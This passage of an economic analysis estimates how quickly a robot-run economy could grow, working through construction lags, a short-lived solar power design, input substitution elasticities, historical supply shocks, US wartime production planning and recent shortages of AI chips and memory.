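Lags matter more as growth gets faster. If capital were ten times as productive, with *k* = 7.9 and the same half-year lag, *g* would rise only about fourfold, to 2.4. Very fast growth therefore depends as much on short construction times as on productive machines.

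The effective lag is about half the construction time, because builders use materials throughout construction, from the start until just before the factory opens. Most factories take one to two years to build, and Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could do it in three to six months. Waiting lists don't count as construction lags. A customer may wait years for a power transformer that takes three months to make, because other orders come first. In a growing economy, transformer makers would expand too, though today's waiting lists would still slow growth for the first few years.

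Binder's overall estimate for Part 1 assumes average lags of six months for buildings and one month for equipment, and doubles the capital cost of mining and fossil fuels to allow for depletion. The resulting growth rate is 0.59 a year at emergency hours (doubling in 14 months), or 0.95 a year if plants never stop (doubling in 9 months). Both figures still assume that nobody consumes anything.

### Recipes for an economy without workers

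All these rates use the recipes of 2017, which companies chose because workers were expensive and capital was cheap. In a robot economy, workers would be cheap and capital expensive. Later in the series, Binder let the recipes change, but only to methods that companies use now or have used in the past.

Robots have no use for offices, driver's cabs or payroll departments. Without these, and with construction as fast as any company has achieved, the maximum growth rate is 0.88 a year. Binder then also assumed that AI manages the average plant more like the best ones, that factories use more robot labor and less machinery, and that equipment makers build cheaper machines that wear out sooner. A machine that lasts 30 years makes little sense in an economy that doubles every year, because the economy is a billion times larger by then and one old machine hardly matters. Together, these three changes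 raise the maximum rate to 1.28 a year, a doubling time of six and a half months.

Older recipes could also raise the growth rate. In 1947, American industry used more workers and less capital per unit of output, and its maximum growth rate with free labor was more than twice that of 2017. Binder compared recipes for 97 goods that had changed little enough over the decades, such as electricity and aluminum, and used a computer to choose the best one for each good from five sets of tables between 1947 and 2017. Together with most of the other changes, this brought the rate to between 1.69 and 1.84 a year. Binder's central range is 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months.

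These changes speed up growth more than free energy would, because they reduce the need for capital in nearly every industry at once. The evidence for them is uneven. An automated factory probably wouldn't need a payroll department, but the estimates of how cheaply companies could build short-lived equipment came from the AI model Claude and aren't based on measurements. The estimated gains from replacing machinery with robot labor rely on studies of small changes in wages, whereas robots and computing would cut the cost of labor by about 92%.

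### Energy that doubles in weeks

New technology could ease the one severe limit in the payback table, the slow reproduction of solar power. A solar farm today takes about a year to generate the energy used to make it, largely because it has to survive outdoors for 25 years. In Part 4, Binder worked out what a solar power system would need if it only had to last one year.

The panel is a plastic film with two thin layers of light-absorbing perovskite crystals. It weighs about 100 grams per square meter, and steel staples hold it to the ground. Iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning iron ore into metal, supply power at night. With a 1,000 km transmission line, the system would take 10.4 days to produce as much energy as its materials and assembly required.

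This leaves out the energy that goes into building the factories for the panels, batteries and cables. Fast growth gives the factories little time to spread that energy over their products: at a growth rate of *g* per day, the average machine is only 1/*g* days old. Binder accounts for this one production step at a time. Smelting the aluminum, for example, adds about 3 days to the payback time directly. A smelting cell must run for 16 days before the energy passing through it equals the energy that went into building it. The cell therefore adds about 3 × 16 × *g* days more. Summed over all the steps, the payback time is

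10.4 + 154*g* days.

Growth can't be faster than 1 divided by the payback time, so the maximum growth rate *g* satisfies 10.4*g* + 154*g*² = 1. This gives *g* = 0.054 per day, or about 20 per year, and energy output would double every 13 days. Delays in making materials and building plants lengthen the doubling time to 16 days. Binder's other designs have doubling times of 9 to 23 days, and a version that relies on factories as capital-heavy as today's doubles in 32 days before counting those delays.

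Much of the design is unproven. No company makes these perovskite cells at scale, and researchers have tested one of the battery's catalysts for only hundreds of hours, not a full year. Some materials would also soon run short. Supplying 18 terawatts, roughly the world's current power use, would take about a third of known cesium reserves, and supplying 100 terawatts would take more than all of them. At a doubling time of 16 days, growing from 18 to 100 terawatts would take about 40 days. Binder expects engineers to find designs that don't need cesium.

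Even if the system worked as planned, the rest of the economy would not double in weeks. Free energy would raise the maximum growth rate only to about 1.5 a year in today's economy, so machine tools, buildings and vehicles would need equally radical redesigns. Binder thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up. Robots, vehicles and computer chips have longer supply chains and could be slower, but Binder finds them much harder to analyze from basic physics.

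### What 398 industries can hide

Each industry in the tables is an average over many products, which can hide one that is hard to expand. Binder, for instance, models robots as a mix of machinery (40%), electronics (30%), motor vehicles (20%) and electrical equipment (10%). The mix has no separate entry for precision reducers, so the model can't show a shortage of them. The capital data are even coarser, because the government publishes them for only about 70 groups of industries. A plant for the most advanced chips therefore appears to need no more capital per dollar of output than the average electronics factory.

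Averaging industries together can make growth look too slow as well as too fast. With free labor, Binder found a rate of 0.54 for the US using 45 industries and 0.61 using 398, partly because finer tables let the fastest-growing mix leave out capital-heavy products that the core doesn't need. Averages make growth look too fast when they hide a slow-growing product that the core needs. One reader of Part 1 thought leading-edge chips were an example, arguing that doubling their production every year would be difficult with current technology and that they might become the binding input by about the fourth doubling.

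Chips may be a bottleneck. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) describes semiconductor manufacturing as the most precise manufacturing process. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* reports that only one company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns, and that each machine costs about $300 million and weighs 180 tons. It also argues that better AI couldn't skip the slow work of getting a new plant to produce good chips, because defects come from interactions among thousands of steps and engineers have to run real wafers to find them.

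Construction also takes a long time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates four to five years for a new cutting-edge chip plant and two years for a major upgrade to an existing one. According to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, chip production probably has the longest delay of all the processes through which AI could help improve AI.

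Binder replied that chips make up too small a share of the economy's capital to slow growth much, even under pessimistic cost assumptions, and that a larger chip industry could make up for long lead times. But Binder had not studied chips in detail and acknowledged that a bottleneck might be "hidden within a larger sector."

The lag formula gives a rough check on this reply. If the economy grows at 0.59 a year, demand for chips rises 14-fold during the four and a half years it takes to build a plant. Chipmakers would have to start 14 plants for each one that current demand could fill. If they spread their spending evenly over the construction period, the delay would effectively make chip plants about four times as expensive. The economy could absorb that, since even a tenfold increase in the cost of all robots and computing leaves a growth rate of 0.46.

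Binder's reply is therefore convincing for an economy that has been growing steadily for years and has planned its chip plants in advance. It is much weaker for the first few years, because a robot economy that started with today's chip plants would have to rely on those plants and upgrades to them until new ones opened.

The reply also assumes that enough money and machinery would let ASML and its suppliers expand as fast as everyone else. American accounts from 2017 offer little evidence on that point, because ASML is Dutch and chipmakers had not yet begun mass production with EUV machines. Another reader of Part 1 suggested that EUV machines might be hard to scale up quickly, while simpler chips would be much easier. In that case, the effect on growth would depend on how well robots and AI could run on chips made without EUV.

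## Can an economy work around an input that will not expand?

If the best chips ran short, robot makers might run AI on simpler ones. Most of the growth calculations so far ignore this option because they assume that each product always needs the same inputs in the same proportions. In the earlier gear example, machinery output stops growing as soon as the gears run out. Real manufacturers can often use less of a scarce input or replace it, but how much this helps depends on how easily they can do it and how much time they have.

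### How much growth a scarce input allows

Economists measure this ease with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which buyers reduce their use of an input, relative to other inputs, when its relative price rises by 1%. Suppose gears double in price while other prices stay the same. With an elasticity of 1, machine makers will use half as many gears for each unit of other inputs. With an elasticity of 0.5 they will use 29% fewer, and with 0.2 only 13% fewer. An elasticity of zero means that inputs are used in fixed proportions, whatever their prices.

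Consider an input that makes up 1% of costs. Let *X* be the amount of this input and *Z* the amount of everything else, both equal to 1 at the start. If the elasticity has a constant value σ, output is

*Y* = (0.01*X*^ρ + 0.99*Z*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

Now hold *X* at 1 and let *Z* grow without limit. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so *Z*^ρ shrinks toward zero. Output then approaches 0.01^(1/ρ), which equals

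100^(σ/(1−σ)).

| Elasticity of substitution | Highest possible output, compared with the start | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 0 |
| 0.05 | 1.27× | 0.35 |
| 0.2 | 3.2× | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 100× | 6.6 |
| 0.8 | 100 million× | 27 |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit |

The 100 in the formula is 1 divided by the cost share. If the scarce input made up 10% of costs instead, an elasticity of 0.5 would allow only a tenfold increase.

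Output approaches the limit gradually. At an elasticity of 0.5, output reaches 9 times its starting level when everything else grows tenfold, and 50 times when everything else grows a hundredfold. The scarce input's share of costs rises from 1% to 9% and then to 50%. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe the same pattern for natural resources in an economy where machines do all the work. If a resource is fixed and hard to replace, it eventually stops growth, and its share of income approaches 100%.

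Once robot makers are using all of the available supply of the scarce input, they can therefore get some further doublings by using it more sparingly. If the supply grows, the limit rises at the same rate. At any elasticity of substitution below 1, the economy still cannot grow faster in the long run than the scarce input does.

At an elasticity of exactly 1, output can grow without limit, but the fixed input still slows growth slightly. If a constant share of output goes into expanding all the other inputs, their growth rate falls by about 0.7% each time they double, or by 7% after ten doublings. At an elasticity of 0.2, by contrast, a robot economy would stall almost at once.

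### Factories cut off from their suppliers

The earthquake and tsunami that struck Japan in March 2011 provided an unusually clean test. *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks* (Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar, 2015) studied the American subsidiaries of Japanese companies. Inputs from Japan made up about 22% of these firms' costs, against 1% for other firms. The study compared the subsidiaries with other multinationals of similar size in similar industries. It lacked monthly production figures for most firms, so it used their exports to Canada and Mexico as a proxy.

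The subsidiaries' output fell by about the same percentage as their imports of parts and materials. In May it was 53% below trend. Separate production data for Japanese carmakers' North American plants show a similar drop of almost 60% and a recovery after about six months.

Output at the subsidiaries fell as much as imports even though they kept most of their workers, who evidently couldn't make up for the missing parts. The equal fall alone wouldn't prove that proportions were fixed, because a firm that simply shrank would show the same pattern. For the subsidiaries, Boehm and colleagues estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.2 between Japanese and other materials, and only 0.03 between materials as a whole and the combination of labor and capital. For other firms that bought from Japan, the elasticity between Japanese and other materials was higher, about 0.4 to 0.6.

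In the 1% example, output could rise by at most 15% with an elasticity of 0.03, about 20-fold with 0.4, and a thousandfold with 0.6. Modest differences in elasticity between firms would therefore imply very different limits on output if they persisted.

The low elasticities might not persist in a longer shortage. Most of the subsidiaries' trade was with their own corporate groups, presumably in specialized parts, and the supply came back within months. A carmaker has little reason to redesign a car around a part that will soon be available again. Boehm and colleagues warn that an elasticity depends on the time horizon. Their estimates are good evidence about the first months of a shortage, but a poor guide to one that everyone expects to last.

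In *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016) studied companies whose suppliers had headquarters in areas hit by any of 41 major American disasters between 1978 and 2013, including hurricanes, floods and blizzards. They left out companies within 300 miles of the supplier, since the disaster might have hit them too.

A supplier in the study typically accounted for about 2.5% of its customer's costs. After a disaster, the supplier's sales growth fell by roughly 4 percentage points, and the customer's fell by 2 to 3 points. A loss proportional to the supplier's cost share would have been about 0.1 points. Customers lost $2.40 in sales for each dollar of sales their suppliers lost.

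Customers lost significant sales only when the supplier made something specialized. Barrot and Sauvagnat measured specialization by whether the supplier's industry made differentiated products, how much the supplier spent on research, and how many patents it had. Precision reducers and advanced chips would probably count as specialized, while sheet steel would not. The distinction should also hold in a growing robot economy, because a maker of standard goods is easier to replace however long the shortage lasts.

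The effect on customers' sales growth disappeared within about two years. This is only weak evidence that firms find alternatives, because the suppliers recovered too.

### Which missing inputs stop production

*In and out of lockdown* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2021) models Britain's first pandemic lockdown, and it had to avoid two absurd results. Official accounts show that steelmakers buy from restaurants, presumably for canteens and business meals, so a model that treats every input as essential would stop steel production when restaurants close. A model in which all inputs can replace each other would let steelmakers use restaurant meals instead of iron.

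Pichler and colleagues had industry analysts rate whether each of 55 industries could keep producing for two months without each of its inputs. Steelmakers could do without restaurants and management consultants, but not without iron or energy. In the version of their model used for the forecast, only inputs rated critical could limit production.

In May 2020 the researchers predicted that British GDP in the second quarter would be 21.5% lower than at the end of 2019. The official estimate was a fall of 22.1%. The Bank of England had forecast a fall of 30%, and the median forecast from other institutions was 16.6%. When the researchers later treated every input as essential and assumed that the lockdown had kept a very large number of people from working, their model produced a fall of about 50%.

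This result doesn't prove that the ratings were right, because a mild shock to a rigid economy can look much like a severe shock to a flexible one. With milder assumptions about the lockdown, the version that treated every input as essential overestimated the fall by only 4 to 6 percentage points. Pichler and colleagues also assumed that imports never ran short, which a robot economy spanning the whole world couldn't rely on.

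Like the earlier simulation of Hungarian firms, the ratings distinguish what an industry buys from what it needs during a brief disruption. Pichler and colleagues considered the ratings valid only for a limited time, so they can't show which inputs a robot economy would need to keep growing for years.

### Germany without Russian gas

In 2021 Germany got 55% of its natural gas from Russia, and gas supplied about 27% of its primary energy (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, *The Power of Substitution*, 2023). After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germans argued about what would happen if the gas stopped. Many feared that chemical and glass plants would close first, forcing the industries they supplied to close too. The German chancellor warned that entire branches of industry would have to shut down (Marginal Revolution, *Substitutes Are Everywhere*, 2023). Studies funded by trade unions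 and business groups predicted that output would fall by 6% to 12%.

A team of economists that included Moll and Schularick estimated a loss of only 1% to 3% in the first year. Their reasoning depended on the difference between an elasticity of zero and one slightly above zero. A 20% cut in gas reduces output by 20% if the elasticity is zero, but by only 2.7% if it is 0.05, which matches the formula from the 1% example.

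Russia began to cut gas deliveries in June 2022 and stopped the main pipeline at the end of August. Over the following winter Germany used about 20% less gas than in previous years, with a drop of 26% in industry and 17% in households. GDP still grew by nearly 2% in 2022, though it fell by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated. Output in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals and glass fell by up to 20%, but total industrial production declined only slightly. Moll and colleagues found no evidence of substantial cascades.

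GDP figures alone can't show exactly how much the cutoff cost, because nobody knows how fast Germany would have grown otherwise, but they make the 12% forecasts very hard to believe. Critics argued that Germany escaped only because it had kept buying Russian gas until August. Moll and colleagues calculate that if the gas had stopped in March, German storage would still have been about 25% full at the end of the winter, instead of 65%.

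Hassan (2023) adds in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution* that such estimates assume governments let prices rise. If a government had held gas prices down for everyone, firms would have had less reason to save gas, and the losses could have been larger.

Germany also had help from abroad. It replaced much of the Russian gas with imports from other countries, and its manufacturers could import gas-intensive products instead of making them. If the whole world ran short of copper or gears, there would be no outside supplier. The German case is strong evidence that losing part of one input doesn't have to shut down all the production that depends on it, but it doesn't show that an economy can keep growing while the supply of that input stays fixed.

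### Why a small cost share can mislead

The economist Charles Hulten showed in 1978 that when an economy uses its resources efficiently, a small change in one industry's productivity changes total output in proportion to that industry's sales divided by GDP. By the same logic, losing 1% of an input that makes up 1% of costs reduces output by only 0.01%, whatever the elasticity of substitution. Hulten's theorem therefore seems to support the view that cheap inputs hardly matter.

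Baqaee and Farhi showed in 2019 why this can fail for large changes. When a hard-to-replace input becomes scarcer, its price rises by a larger percentage than its quantity falls, so its share of costs increases and each further loss does more damage. Baqaee also worked on the 1% to 3% estimate for Germany, which used a model of this kind to study cascades.

The table applies both approaches to an input with a 1% cost share and an elasticity of 0.05.

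| Supply lost | Output lost, from the cost share alone | Output lost at an elasticity of 0.05 | Output lost with fixed proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 10% |
| 20% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 20% |
| 30% | 0.3% | 11% | 30% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 36% | 50% |

A little flexibility prevents most of the damage from a 20% cut, but much less of the damage from a 50% cut.

The last row is the relevant one for a growing economy. If everything else doubles while the gas supply stays the same, each unit of the other inputs has half as much gas. Output is then 36% lower than it would have been with twice the gas, which puts it only 27% above its starting level. Further doublings of the other inputs add almost nothing, so output never reaches twice its starting level, even though the same elasticity would have protected Germany from a bad winter.

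### More time to adapt, but more to adapt to

Substitution is usually easier over years than over months. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021), in *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity*, found that American producers could barely replace energy with other inputs in the short run. After oil prices jumped in the 1970s, however, energy-saving technology began to improve much faster, which made energy considerably easier to replace in the long run.

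The owner of a gas furnace can turn it down but can't easily run it on electricity. When it wears out, the owner can replace it with an electric one. Replacing equipment this way can take decades today, because factories keep it for a long time and add capacity slowly. An economy that doubled every year would adapt much faster, because at least half of its equipment would be less than a year old. Once engineers had a design that used less copper, half of all machines could use it within a year and seven-eighths within three years.

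But such an economy would also have to adapt much more. If output doubles every year and the supply of an input stays constant, the amount used per unit of output has to halve every year. Germany cut its gas use by about 20% with little loss of output, but a cut that size would offset less than four months of growth at this rate. Engineers would then have to find another 20% in the next four months, and again in the four months after that, when the easiest savings had already been made.

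Faster research might make this possible for a while. AI that could do all physical and mental work could presumably design new gears and motors, though it would still have to test whether they lasted. The historical evidence supports the claim that producers respond to lasting shortages, but it includes no case in which they halved their use of a basic input every year for a decade.

### Weak links

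Jones and Tonetti's forecast of slow gains from AI rests on the same mathematics. In their model, production consists of many tasks with an elasticity of substitution below 1. Machines improve much faster than people, so automation raises output by moving tasks from people to machines. As the automated tasks become cheap, total output depends increasingly on the weak links, the tasks that people still do.

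Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, reviewed arguments for and against economic growth of more than 30% a year. They are more optimistic than Jones and Tonetti, partly because people can move between tasks. Suppose machines take over 90% of tasks at negligible cost, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. If no one joins the people doing the remaining 10%, output can rise tenfold. If all the displaced workers join them, each remaining task has ten times as many workers, and output can rise a hundredfold.

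More generally, if a share *f* of tasks remains and people can move freely, output can grow by a factor of

(1/*f*)^(1/(1−σ)).

With an elasticity of zero, the limit is 1/*f*, as in the earlier formula for automating part of an economy. With an elasticity of 0.5, automating half of the remaining 10% raises the limit from 100-fold to 400-fold. The last tasks machines take over can therefore bring the largest gains, and a long period of slow growth could end abruptly.

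The hundredfold figure assumes that machines can do practically unlimited amounts of the automated tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu note that if AI added only nine times the labor that people supply now, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. The result also depends heavily on the elasticity. They cite US estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity between capital and labor. If the elasticity between tasks were only about a third and a quarter of tasks remained, output could rise only eightfold. They consider it quite plausible that this would prevent growth above 30% a year.

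Jones and Tonetti's forecast is about the path toward a robot economy. It doesn't limit how fast such an economy could grow, because no human tasks would be left. The underlying argument still applies to physical inputs. Copper can move between uses just as workers can. If engineers replaced it in half of its uses, the copper they saved would double the supply for the other half, which would let output double once. Ten doublings would require them to cut copper use per unit of output by 99.9%, including in uses where nothing else works as well.

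### Inputs that investment can't produce

Land, sunlight and ores are the main inputs that a robot economy can't make more of. Only about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometers of habitable land are urban or built up, and Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the Earth receives about a thousand times as much energy from sunlight as people use. They conclude that output could grow about a hundredfold even with no gains in efficiency, and that these limits are unlikely to prevent growth above 30% a year.

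Room for a hundredfold expansion would run out in about 17 and a half years at 30% annual growth, or in less than seven if output doubled every year. Erdil and Besiroglu's argument therefore shows that land and energy wouldn't stop very fast growth from starting, but that output could double only six or seven times before efficiency had to improve.

Trammell and Korinek also doubt that natural resources will impose a hard limit in the foreseeable future. Less than 5% of income goes to them, and that share isn't noticeably rising. But a small share is only weak reassurance. With a 5% share, an elasticity of 0.5 and no growth in resource supply, output could rise at most 20-fold. That would take a century at today's growth of around 3% a year, but only a little over four years if output doubled every year.

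If the elasticity were 1, natural resources would limit growth much less. Trammell and Korinek calculate that the long-run growth rate would equal the rate of technological progress divided by the resource share. With a 5% share and progress of 1% a year, output would grow by about 20% a year indefinitely. That is far faster than growth today, but output would double about every four years instead of every year.

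Gears and chips are different because their makers can expand, given enough time. Substitution only has to cover the delay. Suppose new reducer plants take a year to open, reducers make up 1% of costs, and the elasticity of substitution is 0.2. If everything else doubles during that year, output still rises by a factor of 1.93, only slightly less than if reducers had doubled too.

Chip plants take four to five years to build, long enough for the elasticity to matter a great deal. If all other inputs doubled every year for four and a half years, they would grow 23-fold. With chips at a 1% cost share, output would grow about 19-fold before the first new plant opened if the elasticity were 0.5, but only about threefold if it were 0.2.

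## What happened when real industries expanded very quickly?

A shortage of an input does little harm if its producers can expand before everyone else has to wait for it. American munitions production roughly doubled every year for several years in a row during the Second World War, and AI computing has done the same since 2023. In both industries, attempts to relieve a few shortages left production limited by other inputs.

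### Rationing three metals

American munitions output, measured at constant prices, grew from $2.8 billion in 1940 to $31.6 billion in 1942 and $61.3 billion in 1944 (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996, *The Paradox of Planning*). That is a 22-fold increase in four years, or a doubling about every 11 months.

Orders grew even faster than output. In January 1942, the War Production Board, the agency that oversaw industry, added up the military's plans for the year. According to *Full Tide of War*, part of a history by the US Bureau of the Budget, they came to about $60 billion, while the economy could make an estimated $40 billion at most. Contractors ordered machinery, ball bearings and valves, and their suppliers ordered more machinery to keep up. Machine tool makers then had more orders than they could fill without expanding too. That summer and fall, scores, perhaps hundreds, of production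 lines closed briefly because materials had stopped arriving.

Officials first tried to manage the shortages by giving each contract a priority rating. Suppliers had to fill the highest-rated orders first. But many officials gave all their contracts the top rating to avoid blame for delays, so the ratings were soon of little use.

The Board then tried to plan in detail through its Production Requirements Plan, which became mandatory for about 10,000 large contractors in October 1942. Each firm had to report its contracts, stocks and material needs. The Board added up these needs, compared them with the supply, and told each plant how much of each material it could buy. The long list of materials included many chemicals. In effect, the Board was trying to draw a dependency graph of American war industry, with quantities for each plant.

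It had too few staff for this, and the Army and some large manufacturers opposed the plan. TIME reported that the plan had failed because of its own red tape. The firms' reports were still useful because they showed that many firms held far more material than they needed.

The replacement, the Controlled Materials Plan, covered only steel, copper and aluminum. The Board announced it in November 1942 and made it mandatory in July 1943. It worked in four steps:

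1. The Army, the Navy and other government agencies told the Board how much of each metal their programs needed. By August 1943 there were fourteen such agencies, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943).
2. The Board compared the requests with the expected supply and gave each agency a share for the quarter.
3. The agencies divided their shares among their main contractors, who passed portions on to subcontractors. Each portion came with an allotment number that worked like a ration ticket.
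4. Mills shipped metal against these numbers and reported the shipments to the Board. Cheating could bring a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both.

The plan was an unusually direct test of whether managing a few scarce inputs is enough. An agency that received less steel would have to order fewer tanks, so officials expected its demand for engines, rubber and workers to fall as well. They could then avoid managing thousands of other inputs.

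American munitions output rose by 78% between 1942 and 1943, so many historians credit the plan with the success of the country's war production. Landon-Lane and Rockoff found from monthly figures that output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak when the plan became mandatory, and statistical tests showed no acceleration afterward.

By then the metals were no longer very scarce. Copper production peaked in June 1943 and aluminum production in October, because orders fell, not because the mills had reached their limits. In the last quarter of 1943, the agencies requested 27% more carbon steel than was expected to be available, but they distributed allotments for only 96% of the available copper and 88% of the aluminum.

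Given the timing, the plan is very unlikely to have caused the increase in output. The timing is weaker evidence about the effect of the cuts to military programs that the Board had demanded earlier. The Army's supply program for 1942, for example, fell from $62 billion in February to $31 billion in November, which was close to what industry delivered. Reducing total orders may have done more to keep factories running than rationing the three metals did.

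### The parts that ran short next

During some quarters, shipyards had enough steel for every ship on the schedule but too few valves or motors. Boilers, pumps, turbines, forgings and bearings were also short. Synthetic rubber plants needed many of the same parts as aircraft and escort ships, so the rubber program competed with both for them.

The metals plan couldn't solve this, because manufacturers still sold parts under the old priority ratings. Almost 90% of motor orders carried the top rating even in 1944, according to *War Production in 1944*, a report by the Board's chairman. Motor makers therefore filled orders by date, so a ship a year from launch could get its motors before an urgent program did.

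In February 1943 the Board issued Order M-293, which sorted critical parts into three groups. Buyers needed the Board's approval to order parts in the most critical group, and the Board could choose which plant would fill the order. Under a second scheme, the Component Scheduling Plan of June 1943, contractors told their suppliers which ship or tank each part was for and when they needed it, and the suppliers passed this information to their own suppliers. The Board made the scheme compulsory in September and simplified it in February 1944 because the paperwork was unworkable. By the end of 1944 it had concluded that nobody could schedule parts perfectly beyond the third level of subcontracting.

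Materials and parts were also hard to manage separately. Charles Wilson, who ran production for the Board, reportedly complained that aluminum was arriving in sizes and shapes that aircraft makers couldn't use. In February 1943 the Board's chairman put Wilson in charge of both materials and parts. Ferdinand Eberstadt, who had designed the metals plan, had to resign before it took effect.

Ball and roller bearings were among the hardest parts to supply, partly because there were about 30,000 types and sizes. Before the war, customers mostly wanted medium-sized bearings, but weapons needed small and special ones, so companies had to build new plants. When these opened, there wasn't enough alloy steel to run them at capacity. Steel became easier to get, but then key plants lacked workers. By mid-1944, monthly shipments were worth more than four times as much as in mid-1939. The backlog of orders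 fell from ten months of shipments to five.

Engine makers had similar problems. At various times in 1944, shortages of crankshafts, engine blocks, bearings, oil pumps or fuel injectors limited their output. There was plenty of capacity to forge crankshafts but not enough to machine them, and the shortage eased when cuts to the aircraft program freed some machine tools. One company made most of the oil and water pumps and couldn't expand enough to supply the whole industry.

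Engine makers achieved some of their growth in output by delaying spare parts. At the end of 1944, fifteen makers of marine diesel engines had $187 million of unfilled orders for spares. An industry that doubles quickly can postpone repairs in this way for a year or two, but the maximum growth rates are calculated from national accounts on the assumption that it replaces whatever wears out.

The war supports part of the scarce-inputs view. The Board never had to manage everything, and the number of aircraft parts and materials it rationed fell from 23 to 10 during 1944 as suppliers caught up. But a planner has to manage only some of the inputs that have to grow. Bearing output quadrupled and steel valve capacity rose fivefold after a $39 million expansion that began in 1941. If either industry had stayed at its prewar size, production of ships and aircraft would have stopped, however well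 the Board rationed bearings and valves.

American steel mills raised their output by only about a third between 1940 and 1944, while munitions output grew 22-fold. Much of the steel for weapons was diverted from civilian uses. Carmakers, for example, stopped making new cars in 1942. Munitions output could therefore grow very fast for several years without steel output growing nearly as fast.

### AI computing since 2023

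AI computing has expanded about as fast as wartime munitions production. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the world's AI chips has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. In the latest year it grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every nine months, according to a November 2026 estimate in its *Data Insights*.

Much of this comes from better chips. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), performance per chip has risen about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If both figures hold for this period, the number of chips sold has grown only about 1.6-fold a year, doubling every 19 months. Steelmakers can't expect a ton of steel to become 60% more useful every year, so a much larger share of heavy industry's growth would have to come from building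 more plants.

An AI chip consists mainly of logic dies, which do the calculations, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply them with data. Advanced packaging joins the two on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the logic dies and does the packaging. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the HBM.

The table combines estimates from Epoch AI and the market research firm TrendForce with the waiting times for chip plants and turbines discussed earlier. For chip components, AI's share is the share that goes to Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four leading American designers of AI chips.

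| Input | When it was short | AI's share of world supply | Price or cost | Time for supply to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging | Late 2024 to early 2025 | Nearly all, later 80–85% | Fell from 19% to 15% of spending on AI chip components | About a year |
| HBM | Since early 2025 | Nearly all | Rose from 52% to 63% of spending on AI chip components | Probably about three years |
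| Ordinary working memory (DRAM) | 2026, probably 2027 too | Growing at the expense of phones and PCs | Nearly tripled during 2026 | Probably at least two years |
| Most advanced logic wafers | Since early 2026 | About 11% in 2024 and 2025 | Steady at 13–14% of spending on AI chip components | Two years to upgrade a plant, four to five to build one |
| Electric power | Not clearly short yet | About 1% of electricity | – | Up to five years for a gas turbine |

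**Packaging.** TSMC could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later, and 65,000 to 75,000 by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Capacity grew about 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025. This ended the worst of the shortage, though AI companies still bought most of the output.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) became the main bottleneck for AI chips in early 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives one reason American chip designers could keep growing anyway. New US export controls had closed off the Chinese market, where Samsung had shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks in December 2024 alone. This gave other buyers a one-time boost in supply, since they could now get memory that would have gone to China.

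Chip designers also worsened the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by putting more of it on each chip. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the older H200. Some of the growth in HBM's share of costs comes from the extra memory per chip, though the growth also looks like what happens when a scarce input is hard to replace. All three HBM makers are effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and lithography machines.

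**Ordinary memory.** Memory makers responded to AI demand partly by moving capacity away from other products, so the shortage spread to phones and PCs. *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026) reports that smartphone production is shrinking and that PC memory supply may fall in 2027. TrendForce estimates in 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026) put the rise in the contract price of DRAM, the working memory in nearly every computer, at about 80% in the second quarter of 2026, 40% in the third and 20% in the fourth. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) gives a lower TrendForce forecast of 10% to 15% for the fourth quarter. On either forecast, prices will have roughly tripled since the first quarter.

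蘇 also describes how relieving one shortage can worsen another. When server processors became easier to buy, cloud companies ordered more memory to go with them. Memory makers tried to supply it but ran into limits on components, packaging and testing.

In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast that large cloud companies would raise their capital spending by 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027. Memory would account for 47% of that spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. These figures imply that spending on everything except memory would fall by about 9% in 2027.

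The newest forecasts are less extreme. IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026) reports that TrendForce cut its estimate of 2027 memory sales on November 25. Some cloud companies have reduced their orders, but others have quickly bought the DRAM they gave up. TrendForce expects DRAM supply to stay tight all year, though prices may level off in the second half. Flash memory, which stores data when the power is off, should return to oversupply, and its price should be falling steadily by the second quarter, according to 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026).

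Industry sources cited in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) expect DRAM supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% for two or three quarters. TrendForce, however, expects total supply to grow in 2027. Han's figure may refer to what ordinary customers can get while makers restrict shipments, since such a large fall in total output would be hard to explain during a boom.

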